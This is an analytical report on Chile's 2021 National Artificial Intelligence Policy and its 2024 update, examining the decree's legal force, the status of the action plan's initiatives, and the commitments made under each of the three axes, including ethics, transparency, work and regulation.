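# Chile's 2021 National Artificial Intelligence Policy: its three axes, its ethics and the OECD AI Principles

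## What is the policy, who made it and what force does it have?

Chile's National Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*) is the Chilean state's first general plan for AI. President Sebastián Piñera commissioned it in 2019 and signed the decree approving it on 20 September 2021. It runs until 2031. It covers skills, networks and data, research, the use of AI by companies and public bodies, and the ethical, legal and social questions that AI raises. It takes its definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies that includes Chile. The OECD defines AI as a computer system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people define.

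*Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), a decree of the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación (the Ministry of Science), is the text with legal standing. It was published in the *Diario Oficial*, the state gazette. The ministry also issued the policy as a booklet, along with an action plan and a report on its public consultation. The four documents disagree in places, and the decree prevails on the contents of the policy.

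### How the policy came about

In the first half of 2019, while the Ministry of Science was still being set up, it worked with the Ministry of Economy and the Ministry General Secretariat of the Presidency to compare other countries' published AI strategies. Most came from the northern hemisphere, and the three ministries saw a chance for Chile to be among the early countries to have one. They also reviewed the state's own services and found more than 30 AI projects being designed, rolled out or used. The Ministry of Science acknowledges in the decree that public agencies were working on AI without coordinating with one another.

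The ministry took these findings to Piñera, who ordered it to write a policy and an action plan. *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the Ministry of Science's report on the consultation, dates the order to August 2019. According to the ministry's booklet, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, Piñera particularly stressed the need for a specific action plan. He also wanted the policy to consider the opportunities that Chile's history, people and territory offer.

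In September 2019 the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation also gave Piñera and the science minister a report whose title referred to the "urgency" of an AI strategy. The commission was already a month old, so the report reinforced a decision Piñera had made. The report did affect who drafted the policy, because the two academics who had led the writing of the report joined the ministry's expert committee.

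That committee had 12 members and helped prepare the base document. Ten were university professors, although the ministry describes the members as coming from academia, business and civil society. The professors included the computer scientist Marcelo Arenas, the physicist César Hidalgo and the lawyer Alberto Cerda. The other two members were Aisén Etcheverry, who headed the national research agency, and María Pérez, a data scientist at Airbnb. At the same time, the ministry led a drafting group of 12 ministries, four public agencies and the judiciary.

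In October 2020, when the experts had already been at work for a year, the ministry published a general science policy, part of which called for an AI policy and an AI action plan. The decree cites that science policy as its basis.

### Who took part

The ministry first published a provisional table of contents and invited anyone to contribute. More than 1,300 people responded, and by the ministry's count, participants organised 70 discussion groups. Another 400 people met in 69 regional groups across the country. The ministry also ran 15 webinars, with 14 women and 14 men as speakers.

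The decree and the booklet's executive summary put webinar attendance at 5,300, but the booklet later puts it at 6,600. Total participation is more than 7,000 in the consultation report and more than 8,000 in the decree's preamble. Adding the other 1,700 participants to each webinar figure gives 7,000 and 8,300, which probably explains the two totals. On either count, at least three quarters of participants took part by attending a webinar, so the totals are a better measure of reach than of influence on the text.

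A public consultation on the draft then ran from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021 and drew 209 replies, about 14% of them from organisations. The respondents were not representative of the country. According to the ministry's report, 71.3% identified as men and 21.1% as women, and 87.1% had completed a university degree, including 21.1% with a doctorate. Half lived in the Santiago metropolitan region, and nobody replied from the regions of Antofagasta, Maule or O'Higgins.

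Of those who answered the question, 87.2% agreed or strongly agreed with the draft policy's general objective, which was to "empower the country" in using and developing AI while encouraging debate on its dilemmas. The ministry prints that figure prominently in the booklet, although it wrote a different objective after they responded.

### What the decree can and cannot do

On 24 June 2021 the Interministerial Committee on Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, a committee of ministers separate from the drafting group, agreed to propose the policy to the president and to take charge of its execution. Piñera and the science minister, Andrés Couve, signed Decree No. 20 on 20 September. The government launched the policy on 28 October, and the *Diario Oficial* published it on 3 December. (A timeline in the later update puts publication in 2022, which is a mistake.)

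The decree has a single operative article, which only approves the policy, and the policy's full text follows. Piñera issued the decree under article 32 No. 6 of the constitution, which lets the president make regulations and decrees on matters outside the domain of statute. A decree of this kind operates within the executive, where it gives ministries a common direction and a shared list of tasks. Officials can also cite it when they want to start a project.

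The decree has very little force over anyone else. A company that disregards its principles faces no penalty or other consequence under it. The policy leaves binding rules to other instruments. In it, the government promises to support bills on personal data, cybersecurity and computer crime, and leaves a future law or regulation to settle which AI inventions can receive a patent.

The policy gives even ministries only loose direction. Most of the commitments are in the first person plural and the future tense, with verbs such as *impulsaremos* (we will push for), *fomentaremos* (we will encourage) and *promoveremos* (we will promote). Few describe a result that an outsider could check. The Interministerial Committee's responsibility for execution appears only in the ninth recital, one of the paragraphs that give the reasons for a decree, and not in the operative article. The action plan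 is a separate document that the approved text mentions but does not include.

### The objective and the 2031 goal

The decree's objective is to place Chile "in the vanguard" of AI and of global collaboration on it. An ecosystem of research, development and innovation is meant to create new capacities in business, universities and the state that contribute to sustainable development and a better quality of life. The objective includes no numbers or rankings.

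In the booklet's executive summary, the ministry sets a much more specific goal. It wants Chile to be above the OECD average, and the most advanced country in AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, by 2031. The decree contains a weaker and less prominent version of this goal at the end of its description of the three axes. There the ministry writes that the initiatives will allow Chile to "advance" towards reaching and passing the OECD average on various indicators in the medium term, and towards leading the region over the next decade. In the booklet's version of the same sentence, the initiatives will allow Chile to pass the average outright.

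The gap matters for judging the policy in 2031, because Chile could clearly miss the booklet's goal but would find it almost impossible to fail the decree's objective. The OECD comparison has some formal basis, since five of the decree's 28 specific objectives use an OECD level as a benchmark, including one on the number of AI specialists with postgraduate degrees. But the ministry also concedes in the decree that Chile had no indicators or baselines for the use and productivity of AI. The regional half of the goal had a clearer starting point, as the 2020 government AI readiness index cited by the ministry ranked Chile second in Latin America and 47th worldwide, behind Uruguay in 42nd.

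### Principles, axes and actions

Four cross-cutting principles are meant to guide everything in the policy:

- AI should serve people's wellbeing, respect human rights and be secure.
- AI should support sustainable development, with regard for society and the environment.
- AI should be inclusive, which means that it should not discriminate against or harm any group.
- AI policy should be "globalised and evolving", in line with agreements Chile has joined, such as the OECD AI Principles of 2019, but fitted to local conditions.

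The policy's tasks fall under three axes, or thematic parts. Axis 1, enabling factors, covers the trained people, technological infrastructure and data that AI cannot exist without. Axis 2, development and adoption, covers the universities, companies and public bodies that create or use AI. Axis 3 covers ethics, law and regulation, and socioeconomic effects, and the ministry calls it probably the most varied of the three. Each axis has specific objectives, and each objective has one or more priority actions, which are lines of work explained in a paragraph or two.

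| Axis | Objectives | Priority actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enabling factors | 11 | 27 |
| 2. Development and adoption | 7 | 20 |
| 3. Ethics, regulation and socioeconomic effects | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 28 | 70 |

### How much of the action plan was firm

Piñera had asked for a specific plan, and the Ministry of Science's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* looks like one. It breaks the priority actions into numbered initiatives, each with an aim, a responsible body, a status and a start year. The status column shows how much of it anyone had agreed to do. The ministry uses four labels:

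- *Recommendation*: participants in the drafting proposed the initiative, and the agency that ought to carry it out has not confirmed it.
- *Confirmed*: the responsible agency has confirmed that it will carry the initiative out.
- *In progress*: work has started.
- *Completed*: the work was finished at some point since 2020.

The announced total was 185 initiatives, but the numbering stops at 184. They divide as follows.

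| Axis | Recommendation | Confirmed | In progress | Completed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 65 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 48 |
| 3 | 38 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 71 |
| Total | 109 | 36 | 37 | 2 | 184 |

So 59% of the plan consisted of suggestions that the agencies responsible for them had not taken on. The Ministry of Science alone was responsible for some of these, including setting targets to 2030 for Chile's scientific output in AI. Without those targets, the goal of passing the OECD average is hard to test.

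The firmer 41% figure also needs some discounting. Twelve of the 37 initiatives in progress had begun in 2019 or 2020, before the policy existed, so the plan is partly an inventory of work already under way. Of the 36 confirmed initiatives, 19 come from a single part of axis 3, on intellectual property and the creative industries. Confirmation seems to have depended a good deal on which agencies were willing to sign up.

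The labels are also a little unreliable. Initiative 41, on placing doctoral researchers in the technology industry, repeats initiative 29 word for word, yet one is labelled a recommendation and the other "in progress". The industry is responsible for both, and a decree of this kind cannot bind it. Three initiatives are "in progress" with a start year of 2022, although the policy came out in 2021. These slips hardly change the overall picture, but the lack of deadlines is a more serious weakness. In the decree, the ministry promised a plan with time frames for the coming decade, but almost every initiative has only a start year, and none starts later than 2022.

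### The 2024 update

President Gabriel Boric's government, which followed Piñera's in 2022, kept the policy and revised it. It presented the updated policy in May 2024 and announced 177 actions in total. The legal instrument is again a decree approving the text. Decree No. 12, the Ministry of Science's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), is dated 11 April 2024 but was not published in the *Diario Oficial* until 28 January 2025.

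The revision concentrated on axis 3. More than 300 people discussed the future of AI in Chile between June and September 2023, in an assessment run by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Another 640 answered an online consultation between January and March 2024, about three times as many as answered the first one. The ministry reduced the four principles to three and replaced the objective. The new objective is to foster the ethical and responsible development and use of AI, so that it helps to drive Chile's "new model of development and growth". The ministry removed the reference to a place in the vanguard but kept the 2031 horizon.

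The ministry now calls the document a "policy of state", meaning one that outlasts any single government, but its legal form does not guarantee this. Boric's government could rewrite Piñera's policy by decree, without a vote in Congress, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has the same power over the updated text.

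## What do the first two axes commit the state to do?

In most of the 47 priority actions under axes 1 and 2, the state promises to study something, bring people together or design an incentive. The main exceptions are telecommunications projects that were already under way, and the reform of the law on personal data.

A recount of the initiatives in the ministry's action plan shows how firm each part was, with unconfirmed proposals again listed as recommendations.

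| Part | Recommendation | Confirmed | In progress | Completed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 23 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 35 |
| Infrastructure | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| Data | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| Indicators | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Research | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| University and industry links | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Start-ups and innovation | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Business adoption | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
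| AI in the state | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Climate | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 71 | 5 | 35 | 2 | 113 |

### Talent

The Ministry of Science starts by citing an estimate from Talento Digital, a public-private training programme, that Chile was short of about 65,000 digital technology professionals each year. The ministry gives no separate figure for AI. It adds that Chile had about one person in research and development for every thousand workers, an eighth of the OECD average.

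Five of the six talent objectives each cover a different group of learners. For schools, the ministry promises free teaching materials, a curriculum with more computational and critical thinking, training for teachers, and competitions for pupils. Nine of the ten school initiatives in the action plan are recommendations, and the tenth is a programme to teach coding and computational thinking that the Ministry of Education had been running since 2019. One of the bolder recommendations is to amend the General Education Law so that technology professionals could temporarily teach in schools without a qualified teacher while training the school's own staff.

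Technical colleges matter because they had 44% of undergraduate enrolment in 2017. The ministry wants them to teach some AI in every field and wants new certificates that attest to skills and experience instead of course attendance. Universities are meant to teach AI to students of law, business and the humanities as well as engineering. All four university initiatives are recommendations.

Retraining current workers became a separate objective only after the public consultation. Two of the objective's four initiatives were in progress: a Python programming course and a free course for small firms on selling online, which has little to do with AI.

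The postgraduate objective aims to raise the number of people with a master's or doctorate in AI to at least the OECD average, and to find them jobs in universities, firms and the state. It had the most initiatives in progress, four of seven, including a 2020 pilot that set aside state scholarships for doctorates abroad in AI and related technology. The sixth objective covers forecasts of which skills the country will need, and three of its four initiatives were in progress.

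### Infrastructure, and why it lost first place

The draft listed infrastructure before talent. Some respondents to the consultation read the order as a ranking and objected to putting equipment ahead of people's knowledge. According to the ministry's consultation report, no ranking had been intended. But the ministry accepted the argument that skilled people would let Chile supply AI solutions, while equipment alone would leave it a consumer of other countries' technology. It moved talent to first place and made the new order an intended ranking.

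The action plan does not match that ranking. Half of the infrastructure initiatives were in progress, while about a third of the talent initiatives were in progress or completed. Telecommunications had an established agency with tenders to run, while much of the talent agenda depended on the Ministry of Education agreeing to new work.

Chile was well connected by regional standards. More than 82% of the population had internet access, but only 57% of homes had a residential connection, presumably because some people went online only by phone. Large areas outside the cities had too little connectivity for people to use or develop AI.

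The headline objective is to make Chile a "global hub" for the southern hemisphere. In the draft this meant a hub for connectivity, but the final version broadens it to technological infrastructure at the forefront of AI. The ministry also raised the promised quality standards for internet access from "minimum" to "high", but removed a reference to high cybersecurity standards from the objective on storage and computing.

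The projects themselves are mostly ordinary telecommunications work:

- Four tenders for 5G mobile networks.
- About 9,000 km of optical fibre across 13 regions, meant to reach more than 3 million people, and a separate fibre line for the far south.
- A submarine cable to the Asia-Pacific region, which had begun with a feasibility study.
- 1,200 more public Wi-Fi points.
- Better connections for almost 10,000 schools, with speed per pupil due to rise from 30 to 100 kilobits per second by the end of 2029.

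All of these would help people use AI, but they would have made sense without an AI policy. The plan includes much less on computing power, which is a more specific need of AI. The ministry believes the main capacity lies with private companies, so it proposes to map demand and attract investment. It hopes data from Chile's "natural laboratories", places such as the Atacama Desert that are unusually good for science, will create enough demand to bring in global providers. None of the infrastructure initiatives would have the state build new computing capacity for AI.

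### Data, and the fate of one initiative

The part on data has a single objective with six priority actions. According to the policy, the state holds a great deal of useful data but shares it badly. Public bodies used the national open data portal only partially and sporadically. The ministry promises common standards, clearer responsibilities within the state, and ways for researchers to work with sensitive records without compromising anyone's privacy. It also wants companies in the same industry to pool anonymised data, possibly in return for tax benefits.

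Chile's most distinctive asset here is scientific data. Telescopes in the north produce some of the world's largest astronomical datasets, and the country's oceans and ice are valuable for studying climate change. Two bodies are meant to make this data more accessible. The Data Observatory, a foundation in progress since 2019, connects producers of large public datasets with potential users. The Climate Change Observatory was to gather climate data from many sources, starting with the oceans and ice.

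The reform of personal data law shows how a commitment could weaken between the decree and the action plan. The steps are as follows:

1. Objective 1.3.1 calls for an agenda on public-interest data that brings legal certainty.
2. Its first priority action, which the ministry added after the consultation, is to update the rules on personal data. The ministry promises to push the pending legislation forward and to learn from the European Union's data protection regulation.
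3. In the action plan this becomes initiative 50, which is to give the bill "immediate discussion", the fastest track a Chilean president can request, and to send Congress recommendations. The responsible bodies are the Presidency, the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Science. The start year is 2021, and the status is "recommendation".

The president who commissioned the policy and the ministry that wrote it were both responsible for initiative 50, which was to request urgency for a bill, yet the plan lists it as unconfirmed. The request needed no budget or new agency, so it was one of the easiest commitments in the plan.

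Congress did pass the reform in 2024, under Boric, as Law 21.719. The law regulates how companies and public bodies handle personal data and creates an agency to enforce the rules. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. But in August the journalist Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that the agency did not yet exist, although the law required it to be operating by 1 June. Associations of large companies asked for a delay, arguing that they lacked legal certainty without the agency.

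The first proposal was to delay the data protection law until December 2027. In October, the Senado de Chile reported in *Protección de datos personales* (2026) that the bill would not change the law's substantive obligations but would enlarge the agency's council from three members to five. Congress then settled on 15 October 2027, according to the broadcaster 24 Horas in *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The Chamber of Deputies approved the delay in November, which left the bill ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The bill also provides for the council to be appointed early, and the government expects the agency to explain before October how it will apply the law.

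If the delay was published before 1 December, the new rules are still not in force five years after the policy, and Chile's older privacy law, Law 19.628 of 1999, continues to apply until they take effect.

### Research, firms and start-ups

Axis 2 opens with figures showing how little AI Chile and its neighbours produced. Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for less than 5% of the world's AI publications, less than 2% of citations and less than 1% of AI patents. In Chile, an official survey found that 2.2% of firms used data analysis. An exploratory study by the Chilean-American Chamber of Commerce and the Universidad del Desarrollo found that 78% of the firms surveyed did not use their own data to make decisions.

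The two Chilean findings are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that around a fifth of firms used their data. The samples and questions differed, and neither figure directly measures the use of AI. Still, a firm that does not analyse its data is unlikely to train models on it, so it seems safe to conclude that adoption was low.

On research, the ministry promises to direct funds towards AI, attract researchers and change how Chile accredits university programmes. It argues that the existing accreditation criteria do not fit how AI researchers work or how their international community operates. Work on new criteria with the national accreditation commission was in progress. A proposed AI research institute was only a recommendation.

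To bring universities and firms closer together, the ministry proposed joint projects, postgraduate programmes that involve companies, and more freedom for professors to work in industry without harming their careers. Five of the six initiatives were recommendations, and the sixth was a catalogue of successful collaborations.

The policy promises more for start-ups. Four of axis 2's five confirmed initiatives fall under the objective on innovation. Three of these are a bill on venture capital, a technology programme for post-pandemic recovery, and a centre for testing 5G-based businesses. The Ministry of Economy and Corfo, the state development agency, were responsible for those three and for the fifth initiative, which falls outside this objective and would help small firms adopt AI gradually. The ministry and Corfo already had funding programmes that they could direct to AI.

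For established firms, the main proposals are courses for directors and trade associations, a review of existing incentives such as the tax law on research and development, and a public platform listing AI suppliers. The ministry also warns that some organisations feel they must adopt AI when their goals do not require it, or adopt it without managing the risks.

### AI in the state

The ministry makes a similar criticism of the state itself, saying that public bodies buy systems without understanding them and then fail to apply them properly. It notes that a public body's mistakes can harm society more than a company's. It proposes to train officials at every level, add AI targets to the scheme that ties public managers' incentives to performance, and share examples of successful projects.

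Public procurement is the strongest policy tool in this part, because the state can decide what it buys without persuading anyone else. The ministry promises to modernise purchasing so that agencies can acquire AI "correctly", and to create incentives for buying systems developed in Chile. It argues that this would support local firms and give the state tools suited to national conditions. But it does not explain what an agency should do when a foreign system is better or cheaper, and the corresponding initiative was a recommendation. The firmer work on procurement is in axis 3, where guides for buying automated decision systems had been in preparation since 2020.

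Only two of the seven initiatives for the state were in progress. One was a training programme for officials, with support from the Inter-American Development Bank. The other was a tool to estimate the stability of the national electricity grid as conditions change, which is one of the few concrete uses of AI in the two axes.

### Climate and the electricity forecast

The last objective in axis 2 is to use AI against climate change and to limit AI's own environmental impact. The environmental regulator was already working on a plan to monitor compliance remotely using data science and AI. The ministry also promises to review Chile's environmental and energy efficiency laws to account for AI systems.

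To justify that review, the ministry claims that training algorithms will consume half of the world's electricity by 2030. Its source is a web page from Inria, a French research institute. The claim is based on the computing power used for training, which had been doubling every few months. That trend is not enough to predict electricity use, because chips become more efficient and because money, chips and power stations all limit growth.

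The forecast looks badly wrong. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected just under 3% for 2030. Training AI accounts for only part of that. Even if demand were several times higher than projected, it would still be far below half of the world's electricity.

The mistake had few practical consequences. The three efficiency initiatives that follow from this part of the policy were all recommendations, and one of them concerns using AI to save energy elsewhere. Efficient data centres are also worth having even at 3% of world demand. But the claim contains the most dramatic number in the first two axes, and it went into an official decree with one web page as its only source.

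### Targets without baselines or a budget

Three objectives in these axes use the OECD as a benchmark for the number of AI experts, the level of AI research, and the economic growth that AI produces. A priority action also uses this benchmark for investment in science-based start-ups. The ministry gives neither Chile's current value nor the OECD average for any of these measures.

Some of the targets are also hard to interpret. Given its size, Chile would presumably compare its number of experts per head, but the ministry does not say so. The "level" of research could mean papers, citations or spending. The growth target is the most difficult because it requires separating AI's effect on the economy from the effects of everything else.

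The draft had two targets that would have been easier to check, since it aimed for the OECD average in AI adoption by industry and by the state. In the final text, the industry target became the growth target, and the state target became a general aim to speed up modernisation. The ministry gives no reason for either change in its consultation report. When it dropped the adoption targets, it was already adding questions about AI to the national survey of firms and improving a survey of public bodies, and so was starting to collect the data needed to test them.

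The ministry recognised the lack of baselines, and the first objective of axis 2 is to create indicators for science, the economy and the state. Work on the scientific indicators was not due to start until 2022, after the targets were in place, and no agency had confirmed it.

The ministry also attaches no sum to any priority action in the two axes, and the tables in the action plan have no column for costs. Some projects, such as the fibre network, had their own public funding. For the rest, the ministry often writes of "focusing" resources, which can mean redirecting existing scholarships and grants. Without a budget, readers cannot tell which of the plan's 113 initiatives the government would protect if it had to choose.

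The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a research centre, opened in 2021 with funding from the national research agency. Its director was Álvaro Soto, a member of the policy's expert committee. Since 2023 CENIA has published the Latin American AI Index with the United Nations' economic commission for the region, and Chile came first in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions.

Those results support the regional half of the 2031 goal, though a Chilean centre helps compile the index and Chile was already near the top of the region in 2020. They don't measure progress towards the OECD half, because the index compares Chile only with its neighbours.

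## What does the ethics axis say about safety, transparency, work and regulation?

Axis 3 has six parts: ethics, work, consumer relations, intellectual property, cybersecurity and gender. The ethics part covers transparency and the plans for regulating AI. Agencies' commitments were uneven, according to a count of the initiatives in the Ministry of Science's action plan.

| Part | Objectives | Priority actions | Recommendation | Confirmed | In progress | All initiatives |
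|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Work | 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Consumer relations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Intellectual property | 1 | 4 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Gender | 3 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 23 | 38 | 31 | 2 | 71 |

Agencies had confirmed or started 46% of the axis. Without intellectual property, the figure falls to 27%.

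### Which dangers the policy covers

In the decree, the ministry is mainly concerned with harm to people's rights from AI in everyday use. It lists biased algorithms and databases, surveillance based on biometric recognition, and the risk that some groups lose their privacy for the sake of efficiency. It also mentions driverless cars, because fatal accidents raise moral dilemmas and because attackers could hack the cars.

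The ministry warns of several of these dangers without proposing any action on them. It writes that misused biometric surveillance could threaten people's "personality in the digital world", but no priority action in the axis would limit it. The axis has no priority action on driverless cars either.

The ministry does not discuss people losing control of advanced AI systems anywhere in the decree. It comes closest when it says that vulnerabilities in AI systems could lead to "incorrect actions". In the same part, it lists less human intervention among the benefits of using AI to analyse online threats.

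The draft contained a short passage on general AI, meaning AI as versatile as the human mind. The ministry called such AI "distant or hypothetical" and left the passage out of the final text. By contrast, the British government wrote in its national AI strategy, published two days after Piñera signed the decree, that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously.

No Chilean developer was close to building such a system in 2021, so the omission is understandable. But a state that buys AI from abroad still needs someone to check that officials can understand and stop it. The action plan does propose a body, such as a government ethics committee, to supervise AI systems throughout their life cycle. This proposal was a recommendation, and the Ministry of Science alone was responsible for it.

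### Cybersecurity: a reversed objective

The ministry changed its cybersecurity objective between the draft and the decree. The draft objective was to make cybersecurity "a central component" of AI systems, protecting them from attack. The final objective is to make AI "a relevant component" of cybersecurity and cyberdefence, using it to protect other things. Both versions also call for secure technology in general.

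About three quarters of those who answered the consultation question supported the draft wording. In its consultation report, the ministry doesn't explain the reversal. It says it accepted suggestions about controlling the risks of digitalisation, but these if anything favour the original objective.

The change made less practical difference than the wording suggests, because all three priority actions under the draft objective already treated AI mainly as a tool. The ministry wanted to add AI to cybersecurity strategies, use it against attacks on the state, and train specialists. The new objective describes these actions more accurately. The ministry could instead have added actions that fitted the old objective, such as security tests for AI systems that public bodies use. None of the nine final initiatives requires anyone to test or secure an AI system.

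Chile's general cybersecurity rules have become much stronger since then. Congress passed both bills that the ministry had promised to support, a computer crime law in 2022 and a framework law on cybersecurity in 2024. The framework law created the National Cybersecurity Agency, which began work in January 2025, and requires providers of essential services to report serious incidents. These laws can protect AI systems as they do other computer systems, but they set no security standards specific to AI.

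### Transparency in the state

Algorithmic transparency became more prominent after the consultation. The draft listed it as one of five priority actions on governance, while the decree makes it a separate objective (3.1.2).

The ministry uses fairly strong language about public bodies. It writes that information on the decision algorithms they use and the data involved, including training data, must be "timely and clear". It also says the state must look for bias in its systems and reduce the risks to privacy and other fundamental rights.

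The policy's own commitment is weaker. The title of the priority action refers to standards and recommendations for critical applications, but the text below it includes only recommendations, which agencies or companies could try out in risky areas. The action plan has one initiative for the whole objective, a document on unwanted bias and transparency. The Ministry of Science was responsible for writing the document but had not confirmed that it would.

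The legal basis is also weak. The ministry ties the duty to the right of access in the 1999 privacy law, which lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. Someone refused a benefit could use that right to check whether the state had recorded their income correctly, but it is much less clear that they could find out how an algorithm had weighed their income against other factors.

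A further problem is that the decree's glossary defines explainability as making an AI system and its results understandable to experts. Such an explanation may be enough for an auditor, but it would not help most people affected by a decision.

In 2024 the Council for Transparency, which oversees the freedom of information law, issued more specific but non-binding guidance on what public bodies should publish about their automated decision systems. The delayed personal data law goes further, with rights to an explanation and human review of important automated decisions.

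### What sellers should tell consumers

The decree is more specific about companies that use AI on their customers. The ministry wants sellers to tell consumers three things:

- that they are using an AI system;
- why they are processing the consumer's data;
- how they reach a decision that affects the consumer, such as refusing a contract or making a personalised offer.

Sellers should explain this in language that someone with no knowledge of computing can follow, which is a higher standard than the glossary's. The ministry also wants companies to have internal checks that catch unlawful automated decisions and allow for a remedy. For example, it wants the checks to prevent prices from varying with the customer's sex or religion.

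The ministry's draft said that suppliers themselves "must" seek to use fair and explainable algorithms, while the decree says that the ministry will work with suppliers towards this. But the decree also adds references to liability rules and to proper enforcement of consumer protection.

This was one of the firmer parts of the axis, because the consumer agency, Sernac, had confirmed three of the four initiatives. One was a circular on good practice, which it issued in January 2022. Sernac uses such circulars to tell companies how it interprets existing consumer law, but they can't create new duties. A public-private committee was also to recommend changes to consumer rules every 30 months.

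### Work: two forecasts and one confirmed remedy

The ministry cites two sets of figures on automation in Chile:

- The average probability of automation is between 42% and 52%, among the highest in the OECD.
- Automation would affect 1% of jobs at the start of the 2020s, 13% by the end of that decade and 28% by the end of the 2030s. These figures come from the consultancy PwC in 2018.

The first figure is easy to misread, partly because the ministry attaches it to a share "of occupations". An average probability of 50% could mean that half of all jobs are certain to disappear and the rest are safe, or that every job has an even chance. The two cases would require very different policies. The estimate also has no date, whereas PwC's does, and the ministry presents both without reconciling them.

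Both forecasts also predate ChatGPT and later systems, which can do a good deal of writing, programming and office work. I don't expect estimates from before 2022 to be much help in judging which jobs are exposed now.

The decree is inconsistent about which workers are most at risk from automation. In the draft, the ministry explained that automation tends to replace workers with mid-level qualifications because their tasks are more routine. In the decree, it repeats that jobs grow at the top and bottom at the expense of the middle, but adds in the same sentence that the least qualified are more exposed. In the next paragraph, it says the least qualified are not necessarily the most exposed, though they may find it harder to retrain. The inconsistency matters because retraining is the policy's main remedy, and the state has to decide whom to retrain first.

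The ministry writes that AI will create "many more" roles than it removes, citing a 2020 World Economic Forum report. The Forum's main forecast that year was 97 million new roles and 85 million lost, a fairly narrow margin. The ministry does recognise that unemployment is a particular concern in Chile, because social protection there depends on having a job. People who lose their jobs can lose that protection as well as their wages.

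The proposed remedies are mostly better information and help with changing jobs. The ministry would strengthen the state's labour observatory, recommend career moves to workers, and create some form of support for families during the transition. The action plan contains bolder ideas. Companies that automate would have to help retrain their staff instead of simply dismissing them, and firms that bid for state contracts would have to follow good labour practices in their use of AI. Another idea is to review whether labour law can deal with surveillance at work.

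All of those were recommendations. Of the 13 initiatives on work, the Ministry of Labour had confirmed only one, a system that would use AI to suggest new careers and training. The Inter-American Development Bank was paying for it.

The ministry also weakened the second objective on work. The draft objective was to give workers "protection and dispute resolution" when facing automation, while taking care not to harm productivity or the adoption of technology. About 81% of respondents supported this. The final objective is to provide "support". The ministry also dropped the proviso about productivity, so the change did not go entirely against workers.

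I doubt the original wording would have achieved much by itself, because its priority actions were almost the same as the final ones: discussions about people and machines at work, and a review of labour law. Neither version would have created a way to settle disputes. But a union could have quoted the draft objective when asking for one, and the word "support" in the final version is a much weaker basis for that request.

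### Intellectual property and gender

By contrast, every intellectual property initiative was confirmed. The patent office, INAPI, was responsible for nine, including an inventory of AI patents and proposals for legal reform. The Ministry of Culture was responsible for the other ten, which mostly concern training, data and AI tools for the arts and heritage. Culture had its own objective under axis 2 in the draft, so its move explains much of this part's size. The ministry notes an apparent consensus that machines can't own intellectual property rights, and admits that nobody knows whether Chile's current rules help or hinder AI.

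The gender section has 15 initiatives, 14 of which were recommendations. The ministry wants the share of women in AI research and industry to reach at least the OECD level, and considers quotas and tie-break rules to achieve this. It also wants to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and gives the example of facial recognition that works less well on women. This section contains the axis's only proposal for algorithmic audits, which would cover critical applications but begin with self-regulation.

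### An "agile" institution

The ministry is cautious about regulation. It promises to design an "agile" institution that would set requirements for responsible AI, advise existing regulators, and keep the rules flexible and the sector "not over-regulated". The institution would also have to consider under-represented groups, especially children.

The policy proposes mostly voluntary measures. It calls for writing good-practice guides based on pilots, looking for incentives and encouraging commitments from companies. It also calls for exploring regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology under adapted rules. The glossary defines "sandbox" only in the computing sense, as an isolated environment for running software. The Ministry of Economy had confirmed the work on sandboxes, and the procurement guides for automated decision systems were already under way.

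There is a reasonable case for this approach. The technology changes in months, while Congress can take years to amend a law, so a guide is easier to correct. Chile is also a small market, and costly local requirements could keep some foreign suppliers away. In a sandbox, a regulator can learn how a system behaves before writing permanent rules.

The argument against voluntary rules is that they work best on companies that would have behaved well anyway. A person treated unfairly by an algorithm needs a right and someone to enforce it, and a guide provides neither. Flexibility is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's own objective of building "regulatory certainty". The ministry argues that Chile's slow progress on regulation creates uncertainty for researchers and companies, which seems to me to support clear rules at least as much as light ones.

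If existing laws already cover the main harms, guides may be enough for the rest. In 2021 the ministry did not know whether the laws did. It had confirmed a review of current regulation, but the review had not yet taken place.

Under a more developed scheme in the draft, the ministry would have graded uses of AI by how critical they were for fundamental rights and set risk assessments and monitoring to match, though through self-regulation. The ministry removed this scheme from the decree's text on the institution. The action plan kept a version of it, as a confirmed working group that would define the grades and could propose self-regulation or bills. The draft came out four months before the European Commission proposed its risk-based AI Act, so the idea was not simply a copy of that law.

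### UNESCO's assessment and the AI bill

UNESCO's readiness assessment, which Chile carried out in 2023, gave the government a reason to return to regulation. The assessment diagnoses a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, without ranking it against others. UNESCO found relatively strong research and connectivity in Chile, but outdated rules on personal data and cybersecurity. The 2021 policy had already identified both gaps, so on this point the assessment mostly confirmed that the new laws had still not been passed two years later.

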